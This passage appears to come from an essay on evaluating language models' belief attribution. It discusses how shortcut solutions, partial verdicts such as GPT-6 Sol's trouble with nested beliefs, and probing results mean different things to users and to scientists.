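A right answer reached by a shortcut also poses different problems for users and scientists. The shortcut may never fail for a user whose questions all resemble the test, but a scientist still can't count it as belief attribution. The user runs into trouble when the questions change, and the four criteria differ in how well they help anyone foresee this. A high score on one test doesn't help. Varying the stories and wordings may reveal the shortcut, and an intervention may reveal it before anyone has thought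 of a story on which it fails.

Verdicts can also be partial. GPT-6 Sol did well on questions about one character's belief and badly on questions about deeply nested beliefs. Calling it able or unable to attribute beliefs would leave out where it starts to fail, which both the user and the scientist need to know.

The user and the scientist can agree on which answers were right, what the probe recovered and what the intervention changed, and disagree only about how much each result should count. A verdict can mislead if it doesn't state its purpose. "Mistral tracks beliefs" might be a fair summary of a probing result, but a customer could easily take it to mean that Mistral answers questions about beliefs correctly.
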